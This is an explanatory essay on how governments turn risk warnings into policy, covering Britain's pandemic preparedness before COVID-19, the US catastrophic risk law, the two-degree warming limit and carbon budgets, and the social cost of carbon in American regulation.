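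A pandemic does its damage through a network that nobody operates. Research on "polycrisis", meaning crises in several systems that make one another worse, covers cases like this. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between crises with a common cause, crises that set one another off in a chain, and crises that feed back on each other.

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, gives an example of such a feedback. A disease leads the government to restrict daily life, and the restrictions damage the economy. The government borrows to support people and may then be unable to pay for the health care they need. Britain's economic output fell by 25 percent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. A health ministry can influence the first step and a finance ministry can influence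 the borrowing, but neither controls the whole chain.

### What the warnings before COVID-19 asked for

In 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked infectious diseases second among global risks by impact. By 2019 they had dropped to tenth, although that year's report had a chapter on biological risks. The 2020 edition appeared in mid-January, about two weeks after the first reports of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Infectious diseases were again tenth by impact and not among the ten most likely risks. The Forum addresses its reports to leaders in general, and no ministry has to respond to them.

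In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up in 2018, published *A World at Risk*. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It asked heads of government to commit money, countries to appoint a senior coordinator, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank to include preparedness in their economic assessments. It also set indicators of progress for September 2020.

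The Board had said who should act and by when, but no government was obliged to comply. The virus arrived only about three months later, too soon to fairly test whether governments would. Their response to older warnings is better evidence. The Board had reviewed recommendations from panels on the 2009 influenza pandemic and Ebola, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. By mid-2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health security, but none had fully funded its own.

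Hallett's explanation for this is that preparation costs money now, for an event that may never happen, and politicians have more immediate demands to meet. Opposition from threatened industries doesn't explain it well, since few companies profit from an unprepared health service.

Governments may also have thought they were ready. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries by their ability to handle epidemics, put the United States first and Britain second. Both later had higher death rates from Covid-19 than many countries ranked far below them.

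### Britain's national register

Britain went further than the international reports by assigning each risk to a government department. The Department of Health and Social Care was responsible for pandemics. Since 2005 the government has assessed the most serious national risks, and it publishes a summary as the National Risk Register. From 2008 the register listed an influenza pandemic as the country's top risk apart from deliberate attacks, and all 38 local emergency forums in England included it in their own registers.

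The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reported that a government working group had reviewed pandemic plans in February and March 2020 and judged 82 percent of them unable to meet the demands of an actual incident. Only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully considered what to do if suppliers failed, though one lesson of a 2007 exercise was that organizations needed to coordinate their plans with their partners. The government had no detailed plans for shielding vulnerable people, supporting employment or managing disruption to schools.

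Some preparations helped. Officials had stockpiled protective equipment, and a bill they drafted after a 2016 influenza exercise became the basis of the emergency Coronavirus Act. These were instrumental uses of the influenza warning, although officials might have taken the same steps without a risk register.

The assessment also misdirected preparations. For each risk, it used a single "reasonable worst-case scenario".

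| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, over a thousand times the number given in the 2019 assessment for a new disease other than influenza. Hallett concluded that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable after the SARS and MERS outbreaks. Katharine Hammond, who had directed the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff could not realistically have prepared several pandemic scenarios. Her point about staffing is fair, but one scenario with a death toll between 200 and 820,000 would have revealed the gap.

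Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan, did not receive it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

The warning went to the health department, which did not have enough authority over other departments. It could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or make the Treasury pay for economic support. The government had also never agreed how much pandemic risk it would accept, so there was no limit to judge plans against. The Cabinet Office secretariat that coordinated emergency planning had no remit to formally check departments' plans, and it had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

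Senior scientists had noticed some of these weaknesses. In 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but less consistently for preventing them. His successor, Patrick Vallance, warned in July 2019 that the assessment did not capture the links between risks well enough.

Hallett recommended that the Cabinet Office take over preparation for emergencies that affect the whole of government. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), she objected that ministers still planned to leave individual departments in the lead. That July, the UK government (2025) confirmed that it would keep departments in the lead because they know their own sectors, but said the Cabinet Office would now co-lead on risks such as pandemics.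 It also scheduled a national pandemic exercise for that autumn.

The government has since published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, which develop over the medium to long term. Jarvis was asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI, and replied in a written answer to Parliament that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

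### The American law of 2022

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the gravest risks and report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that. It also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test that strategy.

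The research organization RAND published the assessment for the department in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It covered nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

The law specifies who must act and how, but it only requires officials to produce documents and run an exercise. It sets no limit on any of the six dangers. It resembles the old House rule, which required committees to make forecasts without requiring them to use the results. The strategy also concerns help for survivors, which is FEMA's job. FEMA can stockpile food for use after a nuclear war but has little power to prevent one.

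### Whether shared awareness leads to preparation

Defenders of global risk reports can answer that the reports were never meant to produce policy instruments. In its first global risk report, the United Nations argued that perceptions determine which risks institutions prioritize and which policies people will support, however good the technical assessments are. Risks that attract less attention also often lose funding, according to allAfrica. A yearly report that keeps a danger visible could therefore protect funding for addressing it, even if no one cites the report.

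Disaster risk reduction, UNDRR's field, offers some support for this defense. In the 2015 Sendai Framework, governments agreed on targets for reducing disaster deaths and extending early warnings. The United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025) reports that disaster mortality halved and coverage of multi-hazard early warning systems more than doubled during this period. But governments had targets and regular progress reports as well as awareness, and deaths might have fallen anyway as countries became richer and forecasts improved.

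The surveys suggest that awareness of a risk rises more after events than before them. Concern about infectious disease was high after Ebola and had faded by 2019. In the UN survey six years after COVID-19, the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks fell more than that of any other risk listed.

Lack of awareness also may not be the main obstacle. In the first UN survey, respondents gave international institutions an average of 4.7 for identifying risks and 4.1 for reducing them. Weak governance or a lack of political consensus made up 30 percent of their answers about what prevents better risk management. Poor data and wrong priorities, which a risk report can do most to correct, made up 17 percent. These are opinions too, but they are consistent with Britain's experience. Every local forum in England knew about the danger of a pandemic, yet most of the plans were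 inadequate.

The United Nations' first risk report ended with three commitments by the Secretary-General: a team to study false information, new procedures for responding to global shocks, and a second risk report by December 2026. The second report came out in September.

Pandemic risk has stayed on Britain's register for longer. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition lists a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the two most severe risks facing the country. The register also ranked a pandemic at the top in 2019, so only another audit of departments' plans could establish whether the departments are better prepared this time.

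## The two-degree limit and carbon budgets

The global risk reports ranked dangers but set no limit on any of them. Governments agreed on a limit for global warming in 2010, when they met in Cancún under the United Nations climate convention and undertook to keep the rise in average temperature since pre-industrial times below 2°C. In Paris in 2015 they changed this to "well below" 2°C and promised to try for 1.5°C. Governments chose these temperatures, but scientists can use physics to convert either one into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that can be emitted without exceeding the limit. Parliaments and courts have relied on such budgets.

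### From a remark to a treaty

William Nordhaus, the economist who attacked Forrester's world model in 1973, was perhaps also the first person to suggest two degrees as a critical limit. During a year at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, he shared an office with a climatologist who asked whether he knew about climate change. He answered "a little bit, not much", as he recalled in an interview with IIASA (2019). He then added carbon dioxide to an energy model he had already built. The result was his working paper *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), which IIASA did not intend to distribute outside the institute.

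Nordhaus wrote in the 1970s that distinct climates of the past had differed by about 5°C and that the present one was near the warm end, so another 2 or 3°C would take the world outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. *Two degrees* (2014), a history by the climate news site Carbon Brief, quotes this remark and calls it tangential to his papers of that decade. The remark described past climates and did not estimate the damage from going beyond them. Nordhaus also counted from the temperature of the 1970s, whereas the later limit counts from before industrialization.

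In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute compared several possible limits, including limits on sea level and carbon dioxide concentration. For temperature they proposed 2°C. But they also warned that warming beyond 1°C might bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses", so their report could have supported a 1°C limit instead.

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, reasoned much as Nordhaus had. It put the highest global average temperature of the recent geological past at 16.1°C and added half a degree to get a maximum of 16.6°C, about 2°C above the pre-industrial level. Geologists could supply the first figure, but the extra half degree was the council's own judgment. Without it, the limit would have been about 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level.

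A year later the European Union's environment ministers declared that warming should not exceed 2°C. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, was one of them, so the German council is a likely route from the research to the policy. The United States resisted the limit for longer. At a summit in 2008, American diplomats reportedly removed references to two degrees from a text that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 recognized "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and governments made the limit official at Cancún.

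Just before the Paris conference, Knutti, Rogelj and other climate scientists pointed out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. They described two degrees as a political consensus on what policymakers considered both achievable and tolerable. The 1.5°C goal has a similar history. More than a hundred countries supported it by 2015, with small island states pressing hardest, and governments asked the IPCC to assess it only after they had adopted it.

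Scientists did show that the choice of limit mattered. Knutti and colleagues cite an estimate that very hot days become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C. But they found no good evidence of a single global threshold at which a safe climate becomes dangerous.

### Why carbon dioxide allows a budget

Methane lasts only about a decade in the air, so the warming it causes depends mainly on how much people have emitted recently. Carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the air for centuries. As its concentration rises, each further tonne in the air traps less additional heat, but the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of emissions. These effects roughly cancel, so warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to the total ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. *Opportunities and challenges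 in using remaining carbon budgets to guide climate policy* (Matthews, Tokarska and colleagues, 2020) reports that this relationship holds across a wide range of climate models and emission scenarios.

It follows that any temperature limit implies a maximum total, and that warming stops only when net emissions fall to about zero. The amount left is

budget = (limit − warming so far − non-CO₂ warming − later warming) ÷ warming per tonne − missing feedbacks.

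Non-CO₂ warming is what methane, other gases and particles will add from now on. Some of it comes from cleaner air, because haze cools the planet and cutting carbon dioxide emissions also removes haze. Later warming is any warming that occurs after carbon dioxide emissions stop, and its central estimate is zero. The last term allows for processes the models leave out, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

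Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, supply the latest inputs. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, other pollutants will add 0.10°C, and the missing feedbacks are worth 7 billion tonnes. For 1.5°C, in billions of tonnes:

(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 − 7 ≈ 349

That total counts from the middle of the decade. People emitted another 213 billion tonnes before the decade ended, which leaves about 136 billion from the start of 2026. Forster and colleagues give 130 billion, presumably because their inputs are less rounded. At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, 130 billion would last a little over three years. If emissions fell in a straight line instead, they would have to reach zero in just over six years to stay within that amount.

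For 2°C, the same inputs give about 1,250 billion tonnes, but the published budget is 1,050 billion. Other pollutants probably explain most of the difference, which would require them to add just under 0.2°C of warming instead of 0.10°C. The published budget would last 25 years at the current rate of emissions.

Small changes in the assumptions matter greatly for the lower limit. The first four rows of the table are published estimates, and the others apply a change to the first row.

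| Assumption | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Budget for 2°C (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent chance of staying below the limit | 130 | 1,050 |
| 67 percent chance | 80 | 860 |
| 83 percent chance | 30 | 690 |
| 90 percent chance | 10 | 600 |
| Warming so far is 0.03°C higher | about 60 | about 980 |
| Deeper cuts in other pollutants than expected | up to 330 | up to 1,250 |
| Shallower cuts in other pollutants than expected | as low as −70 | as low as 850 |

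A hundredth of a degree of warming corresponds to 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or half a year of emissions. How much other pollutants are cut can change the carbon budget by about 200 billion tonnes, more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5°C. For the same reason, *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026), written by climate scientists for Carbon Brief, argues that ending net carbon dioxide emissions will not be enough without stringent cuts in methane.

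### British budgets and the courts

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about 12 years in advance. These budgets cover all the main greenhouse gases, and nobody calculates them by dividing up the remaining global carbon budget. The two-degree limit influenced them only indirectly. The government's advisory committee assumed that the world would have to halve its emissions by 2050 to keep warming close to 2°C, and that British emissions per person should then be no higher than the global average. That implied a target of cutting British emissions by at least 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019, after the IPCC reported on 1.5°C of warming, Parliament raised the target to net zero.

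The first budget allowed 3,018 million tonnes for 2008–2012, and the sixth allows 965 million for 2033–2037. Britain met the first three, with emissions about 15 percent below the third budget's limit, and by 2024 its emissions were roughly 54 percent below the 1990 level. The budgets account for only part of this fall. The 2008 recession and the pandemic made them easier to meet, and gas was already replacing coal in the 1990s. The figures also leave out emissions from making the goods that Britain imports.

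The Act's effect on the government's conduct is easier to demonstrate. In July 2022 the High Court found the government's net-zero strategy unlawful, partly because ministers had approved it without knowing how they would achieve the last 5 percent of the cuts for the sixth budget. In May 2024 it rejected the replacement plan too, because the minister had assumed that every policy would achieve all its planned cuts. Each time the government had to write a new plan. The judges could not make it insulate homes or close power stations, and a later Parliament can repeal the Act. The Conservative Party, which had set several of the budgets while in government, promised in October 2025 to do so.

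In Germany, judges worked with a national share of the global carbon budget. The country's 2019 climate law required a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030 but was vague about the following decades, and a group of mostly young people challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a different body from the one that proposed two degrees in 1995, had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. This figure assumed a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.75°C and an equal share of the global budget per person. The 2019 law would have let the country use up most of its share by 2030. In March 2021, the court reasoned that people would then face drastic restrictions on their freedom, because almost everything they do still causes emissions.

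The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to specify cuts for the years after 2030. It did not order a stricter target for 2030, and it declined to enforce the 6.7-billion-tonne budget because the estimate was too uncertain. Within months, with an election approaching, the governing parties went further than the ruling required, raising the 2030 target to 65 percent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. A budget of 8 billion tonnes would probably have led to the same ruling, so the judges relied more on the budget being finite than on its size. By 2024, German emissions had fallen about 48 percent from 1990, partly because industrial production was weak. That year the legislature dropped the binding yearly limits for separate sectors, such as transport.

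In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave the temperature limit legal weight for all countries in an advisory opinion that the United Nations General Assembly had requested. The court concluded that 1.5°C had become the agreed primary goal of the Paris Agreement. It also found that countries' pledges must reflect their highest possible ambition and together be capable of meeting the goal, and that a country that breaches its obligations may owe reparations. The opinion is not binding, and it does not specify how many tonnes any country may emit. It may matter most in national courts, where claimants can cite it against their own governments.

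World emissions have not fallen. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected record of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the year. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement will probably dip by 0.4 percent, largely because the conflict with Iran reduced oil use, but emissions from burning peat and degraded forests will more than make up for the drop. Growth has still slowed, from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before 2016 to 0.3 percent a year since. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Governments subsidized these technologies partly to meet climate targets and partly for cheap energy and industrial advantage, so it is unclear how much the two-degree limit sped up their spread.

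### What the critics object to

David Victor and Charles Kennel proposed in *Nature* in 2014 that governments abandon the two-degree goal, because they thought it was effectively unachievable and let politicians pretend to act. They wanted to replace it with a set of "vital signs" for the planet, including the heat stored in the oceans. Knutti and colleagues agreed that the number was a compromise and had not produced the necessary emissions cuts. But they defended temperature as the best quantity to limit, because people have measured it for over a century, know what drives it and can relate it to damage around the world. Records of ocean heat are short, and the deep ocean warms centuries after the surface. A limit on the concentration of carbon dioxide, like the planetary boundary of 350 parts per million, has the drawback that temperatures keep rising for decades after the concentration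 stabilizes.

Knutti and colleagues compared choosing a target to agreeing on one speed limit for every road. They also argued that the dispute over 1.5 or 2°C mattered little in practice, since both limits required much the same decisions at first. That argument was good in 2015 but is weaker now that the carbon budget for 2°C is eight times the budget for 1.5°C. Emissions would still have to start falling immediately under either limit.

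The objection about precision is harder to dismiss. The likely range for human-caused warming over 2016–2025 is 1.0 to 1.5°C, and if the true figure is at the upper end, the budget for 1.5°C ran out years ago. The percentages in the table account only for uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to each tonne, not for this uncertainty about past warming. Matthews and colleagues showed that choices of method widen the spread, such as whether scientists average air temperatures everywhere or use water temperatures at sea. Earlier studies put the difference between these two methods at about 0.1°C, equivalent to 220 billion tonnes, although better data have since narrowed it.

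In response, Matthews and colleagues recommended that researchers count only human-caused warming, use 1850–1900 as the baseline, state the chosen probability and add up emissions until they reach net zero. Common definitions would prevent needless disagreement between studies, but they can't reduce the uncertainty in the climate's response. A government could still use a budget of 1,050 billion tonnes if it were off by 100 billion, but not a budget of 130 billion with the same error.

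Critics also complain that the deadline keeps moving. The political scientist Oliver Geden argued in 2015 that scientific advisers were keeping the two-degree goal alive by assuming that ever more carbon dioxide would be removed in the future. Estimates of the budget have indeed jumped. In 2018 the IPCC raised its figure for 1.5°C by about 300 billion tonnes, or seven years of emissions, mostly because of improved methods. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes, despite emissions of 42 billion in the meantime, because human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Headline readers therefore heard two years in a row that about three years were left. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gave 150 billion, which was higher than the figure Forster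 and colleagues had published in June. The project's previous figure, in Friedlingstein's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), was 170 billion, so its estimate had fallen by only half a year's emissions.

Over a longer period, the projected dates for exhausting the carbon budgets have moved by only a few years. Knutti and colleagues wrote in 2015 that current emissions would use up the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C in about 30 years, or around 2045. The 2026 estimate of 860 billion tonnes would run out in 2046. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the IPCC's budget of 580 billion tonnes from 2018 would have lasted until late 2031 at a constant 42 billion tonnes a year. The latest estimate brings that date forward to early 2029.

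The most serious weakness of the global carbon budget is that it is not divided among countries, and Matthews and colleagues do not dispute this. The United Nations convention deliberately leaves countries to decide how to set their targets. Most have used the sharing principle that favors them, and the targets add up to more than the budget. Matthews and colleagues want an international process that repeatedly checks national budgets against the global one and tightens them, but the governments that benefit from having no such process would have to agree to it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits for individual countries, and the United States never joined. In Paris, almost every country accepted a temperature limit without national shares, which is good evidence that they had objected to the sharing.

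### As warming passes 1.5°C

The global limit fully meets two of the five conditions, because countries can measure their emissions in tonnes and the temperature limit implies a maximum total. It partly meets two more. The Paris Agreement is addressed to governments, but no government controls the world's total. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and review their collective progress, but no procedure makes their pledges fit the budget. The global limit does not meet the fifth condition, a rule for sharing the task. Britain's budgets meet all five within one country, because Parliament could choose the national share itself and leave ministers to divide it among sectors.

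Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade, which would take it past 1.5°C around 2030. The United Nations Environment Programme now considers a breach unavoidable in its latest annual assessment, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarizes. In the assessment's best case, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting emissions by 45 percent by 2035. Countries' current pledges, if kept, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

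Once the carbon budget for 1.5°C is used up, the same formula gives the amount of carbon dioxide that people would have to remove. Lowering the temperature by 0.2 to 0.3°C would mean removing roughly 440 to 670 billion tonnes, or 10 to 15 years of current emissions, if removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it. Forster and colleagues caution that this may not hold for large amounts. Deep cuts in methane would reduce the amount to be removed. New removal methods, not counting forests, currently remove less carbon dioxide in a year than the world emits from fossil fuels in half an hour, according to the Global Carbon Project.

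Some uses of the 1.5°C limit will continue after warming exceeds it. Net-zero laws do not depend on 1.5°C in particular, because stopping warming at any level requires cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero. The International Court of Justice's standard is more open to challenge, since governments may argue that no one can have a duty to meet a goal the world has already missed. Claimants can answer that the duty is now to bring warming back down to 1.5°C.

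Negotiators at the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 considered a draft in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) that expressed concern that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C and resolved to limit the size and length of the overshoot. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the proposed pact failed after the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text with no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The Paris promise of "well below" 2°C still applies, but governments have never said how far below. For an even chance of staying under 1.7°C, the world can emit another 500 billion tonnes. For 1.8°C it can emit 680 billion, a difference of more than four years of emissions.

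## The social cost of carbon in regulation

The social cost of carbon puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, whereas a carbon budget limits the total. The price is the present value of all the damage that one more tonne will do. Officials use it to compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, but nobody pays it as a tax. If a standard for new trucks would prevent a million tonnes of emissions and the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne, they add $50 million to the standard's benefits. American agencies made such calculations from 2008 until the White House told them to stop in 2025.

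### From one tonne to a dollar figure

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, emissions, climate and damages. Nordhaus built one of the best known, DICE, and from 2010 the US government averaged its results with those of two others, FUND and PAGE. The economist Maureen Cropper, in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), a set of reviews for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), divides the calculation into four steps. They work roughly like this:

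1. Project the world's population, output and emissions over the coming centuries. This is the baseline.
2. Calculate how much the climate will warm, with the baseline emissions and then with one more tonne.
3. Estimate the damage in both cases, and subtract to find what the extra tonne causes each year.
4. Discount each year's damage to its value today, and add up the results.

In symbols, with r as the discount rate,

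social cost = sum over all years t of (extra damage in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Since 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming, one tonne causes 0.45 trillionths of a degree. The 2016 version of DICE sets yearly damage at 0.236 percent of world output times the square of the warming, or 2.1 percent of output at 3°C. At that temperature, damage rises by about 1.4 percent of output per degree. If the world economy then produces $500 trillion a year, this comes to $7 trillion per degree, and the extra tonne's share is about $3 a year. (The temperature and output are illustrative.)

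In a full model, the yearly damage starts lower and grows. A constant $3 a year for 200 years is enough to show how much the social cost of carbon depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value today | Share from damage after year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $147 | 36% |
| 3% | $100 | 23% |
| 5% | $60 | 9% |
| 7% | $43 | 3% |

At a discount rate of 2 percent, $3 of damage a century from now is worth 41 cents today, compared with a third of a cent at 7 percent.

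Economists give two main reasons for discounting. People prefer to have good things sooner, and future generations will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. A common formula combines the two:

discount rate = impatience + (weight on inequality × growth of income per person)

The discount rate equals impatience plus the growth rate multiplied by a weight. If impatience is 0.2 percent, growth is 1.5 percent and the weight is 1.2, the discount rate is 2 percent. With the same growth, raising impatience to 1 percent and the weight to 2 gives 4 percent. Growth is a forecast and may be wrong. Some economists infer impatience and the weight from how people save and invest, and others treat them as ethical judgments about what people today owe future generations.

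### Whose damage counts

Most published estimates include damage worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Some policymakers want American agencies to count only damage to the United States, which gives a much lower figure.

The main argument for counting damage to other countries is reciprocity. Suppose ten countries each emit a tonne that does $100 of damage, spread equally among them, and would cost $20 to avoid. A country that counts only its own $10 of damage from each tonne will refuse to spend the $20. If all ten refuse, each suffers $100 of damage from the ten tonnes, which they could have avoided by counting the full damage and spending $20 each. But a country that pays while the other nine refuse has a net loss of $10.

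Supporters of the domestic figure doubt that other countries would reciprocate fully. Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, add that American trade, defense and monetary policies also affect foreigners, yet seem to be based on costs and benefits to Americans. Supporters of the global figure reply that damage abroad can also hurt Americans, so domestic and foreign damage cannot be clearly separated. The choice between the figures depends on what a government owes to foreigners and expects from them, which a climate model cannot determine.

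### How the number entered American rules

American agencies could use an existing procedure for the social cost of carbon. President Clinton's 1993 order on regulation already required them to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules, and to adopt a rule only if its benefits justified its costs. In 2003 the Bush administration added instructions, known as Circular A-4, to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and to count domestic effects, according to *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

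For some years, federal agencies left carbon emissions out of their cost-benefit analyses. The Department of Transportation left them out when it set fuel economy standards for light trucks, on the grounds that estimates of the damage varied too widely. States and environmental groups sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the standards were "arbitrary and capricious", partly because the department had put no monetary value on carbon emissions. The judges accepted that the estimates covered a wide range, but reasoned that the right value was certainly not zero, and that omitting carbon amounted to valuing it at zero.

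Agencies then chose their own values. Hahn and Ritz found that EPA once used central estimates of $40 and $68 a tonne, while the Department of Energy used $33. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on common figures. The table shows how the main official value changed.

| Period | Value per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $21 | World | 3% |
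| Obama, later | $42 | World | 3% |
| Trump, first term | $1 to $8 | United States | 7% and 3% |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | World | 3% |
| EPA under Biden, 2023 | $190 | World | 2% |
| Trump, since 2025 | None | | |

The figures use different years' prices, and some refer to emissions in different years. Friedman's New York Times article gives the later Obama value and the $190 figure, and Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives the $51 figure.

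A fairer comparison takes a tonne emitted in 2030 and keeps the discount rate at 2.5 percent. In 2010 the working group put the damage at $50, or about $61 in 2020 prices. Its 2021 estimate was $89, and EPA's new method gave $140 in 2023. Better science and new methods therefore explain a good part of the increase since 2010. But lowering the discount rate by one percentage point, to 1.5 percent, raised EPA's figure to $380, a larger increase than those changes produced together.

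EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) followed most of the advice of a National Academies committee, which in 2017 had recommended a different modeling framework and a new approach to discounting. The replication guide *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains that EPA replaced the three old models with three ways of estimating damage and weighted them equally. One estimates the effects on separate sectors, such as farming and health, for areas within countries, and another does so country by country. The third draws on earlier studies of damage to the whole economy. Cropper called the result "a huge advance", though she had co-chaired the committee whose advice EPA was following. In *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, the research institute Resources for the Future defended an earlier draft as the best available science, but its own researchers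 had helped to build one of the three damage estimates.

### Whether it changed any rules

Hahn and Ritz made the first systematic attempt to find out whether the social cost of carbon mattered. They compared the results of 53 cost-benefit analyses from federal rules between May 2008 and April 2013, with and without carbon savings. Benefits exceeded costs in 50 of them, almost always even without the carbon savings. The other three showed a net loss even with carbon savings included. EPA apparently adopted those rules anyway because pollution laws required it to set standards.

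More than half of the policies were energy standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors, which helps to explain the result. Suppose a standard costs $100 million, saves $150 million of electricity and prevents a million tonnes of emissions. Its net benefit is $50 million without carbon and $71 million with carbon valued at $21 a tonne, so it passes either way. Counting carbon can change the outcome only when a rule's other benefits fall a little short of its costs.

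The social cost of carbon could also have influenced how strict a rule was. Hahn and Ritz had figures for 202 options across 43 policies, and including it changed the ranking of the options in a few cases. They could not tell whether it changed what the agency chose.

This is good evidence that the social cost of carbon had little effect in its early years, but it has two gaps. Hahn and Ritz could not observe rules that agencies considered but never proposed. They doubted that carbon mattered much in those choices, because laws and court decisions usually determine what an agency must regulate. Their sample also ends in early 2013, when the official value was still close to $21.

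The vehicle standards that EPA adopted in 2024 allow a rough check at the higher value. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA expected the standards for cars and lighter trucks to prevent 7.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055, with a net benefit of about $2 trillion. At $190 a tonne, carbon accounts for roughly $1.4 trillion of this. The standards for heavy trucks had a net benefit of $280 billion, about $195 billion of it from carbon. Carbon supplied most of the net benefit in both cases, but both standards would still have passed without it. (These sums treat all greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide and ignore when the emissions occur.)

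The low values for the social cost of carbon used in Trump's first term played a role in several decisions to repeal or weaken rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the same administration chose the values and wanted the rules repealed or weakened, so it may have used them mainly to justify those decisions, which would be symbolic use.

### Pindyck's critique

In a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called the models close to useless for policy analysis. He argued that modelers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, and that nobody knows how strongly the climate will respond to more carbon dioxide. He was harshest about the damage functions, the equations that convert warming into lost output, which he said modelers had made up with no basis in theory or data. Nordhaus had made much the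 same criticism of Forrester's world model forty years earlier.

The DICE equation calculates climate damage as 0.236 percent of output multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. An equation that used the cube could give the same damage at 3°C, 2.1 percent of output, so data for that temperature alone could not show which equation was right. At 6°C, the square gives damage of 8.5 percent and the cube gives 17 percent. Nobody has observed a modern economy at either temperature. The choice affects the cost of an extra tonne of emissions even at 3°C, where the cube makes it 50 percent higher because damage is rising faster at that point.

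Pindyck also thought that the models missed what matters most, the chance of a catastrophe. In 2019 he published an alternative. He asked experts how likely climate change was to cause extreme losses, such as a fall of 20 percent or more in world output, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. He then calculated

average social cost = present value of the output lost ÷ tonnes of emissions avoided

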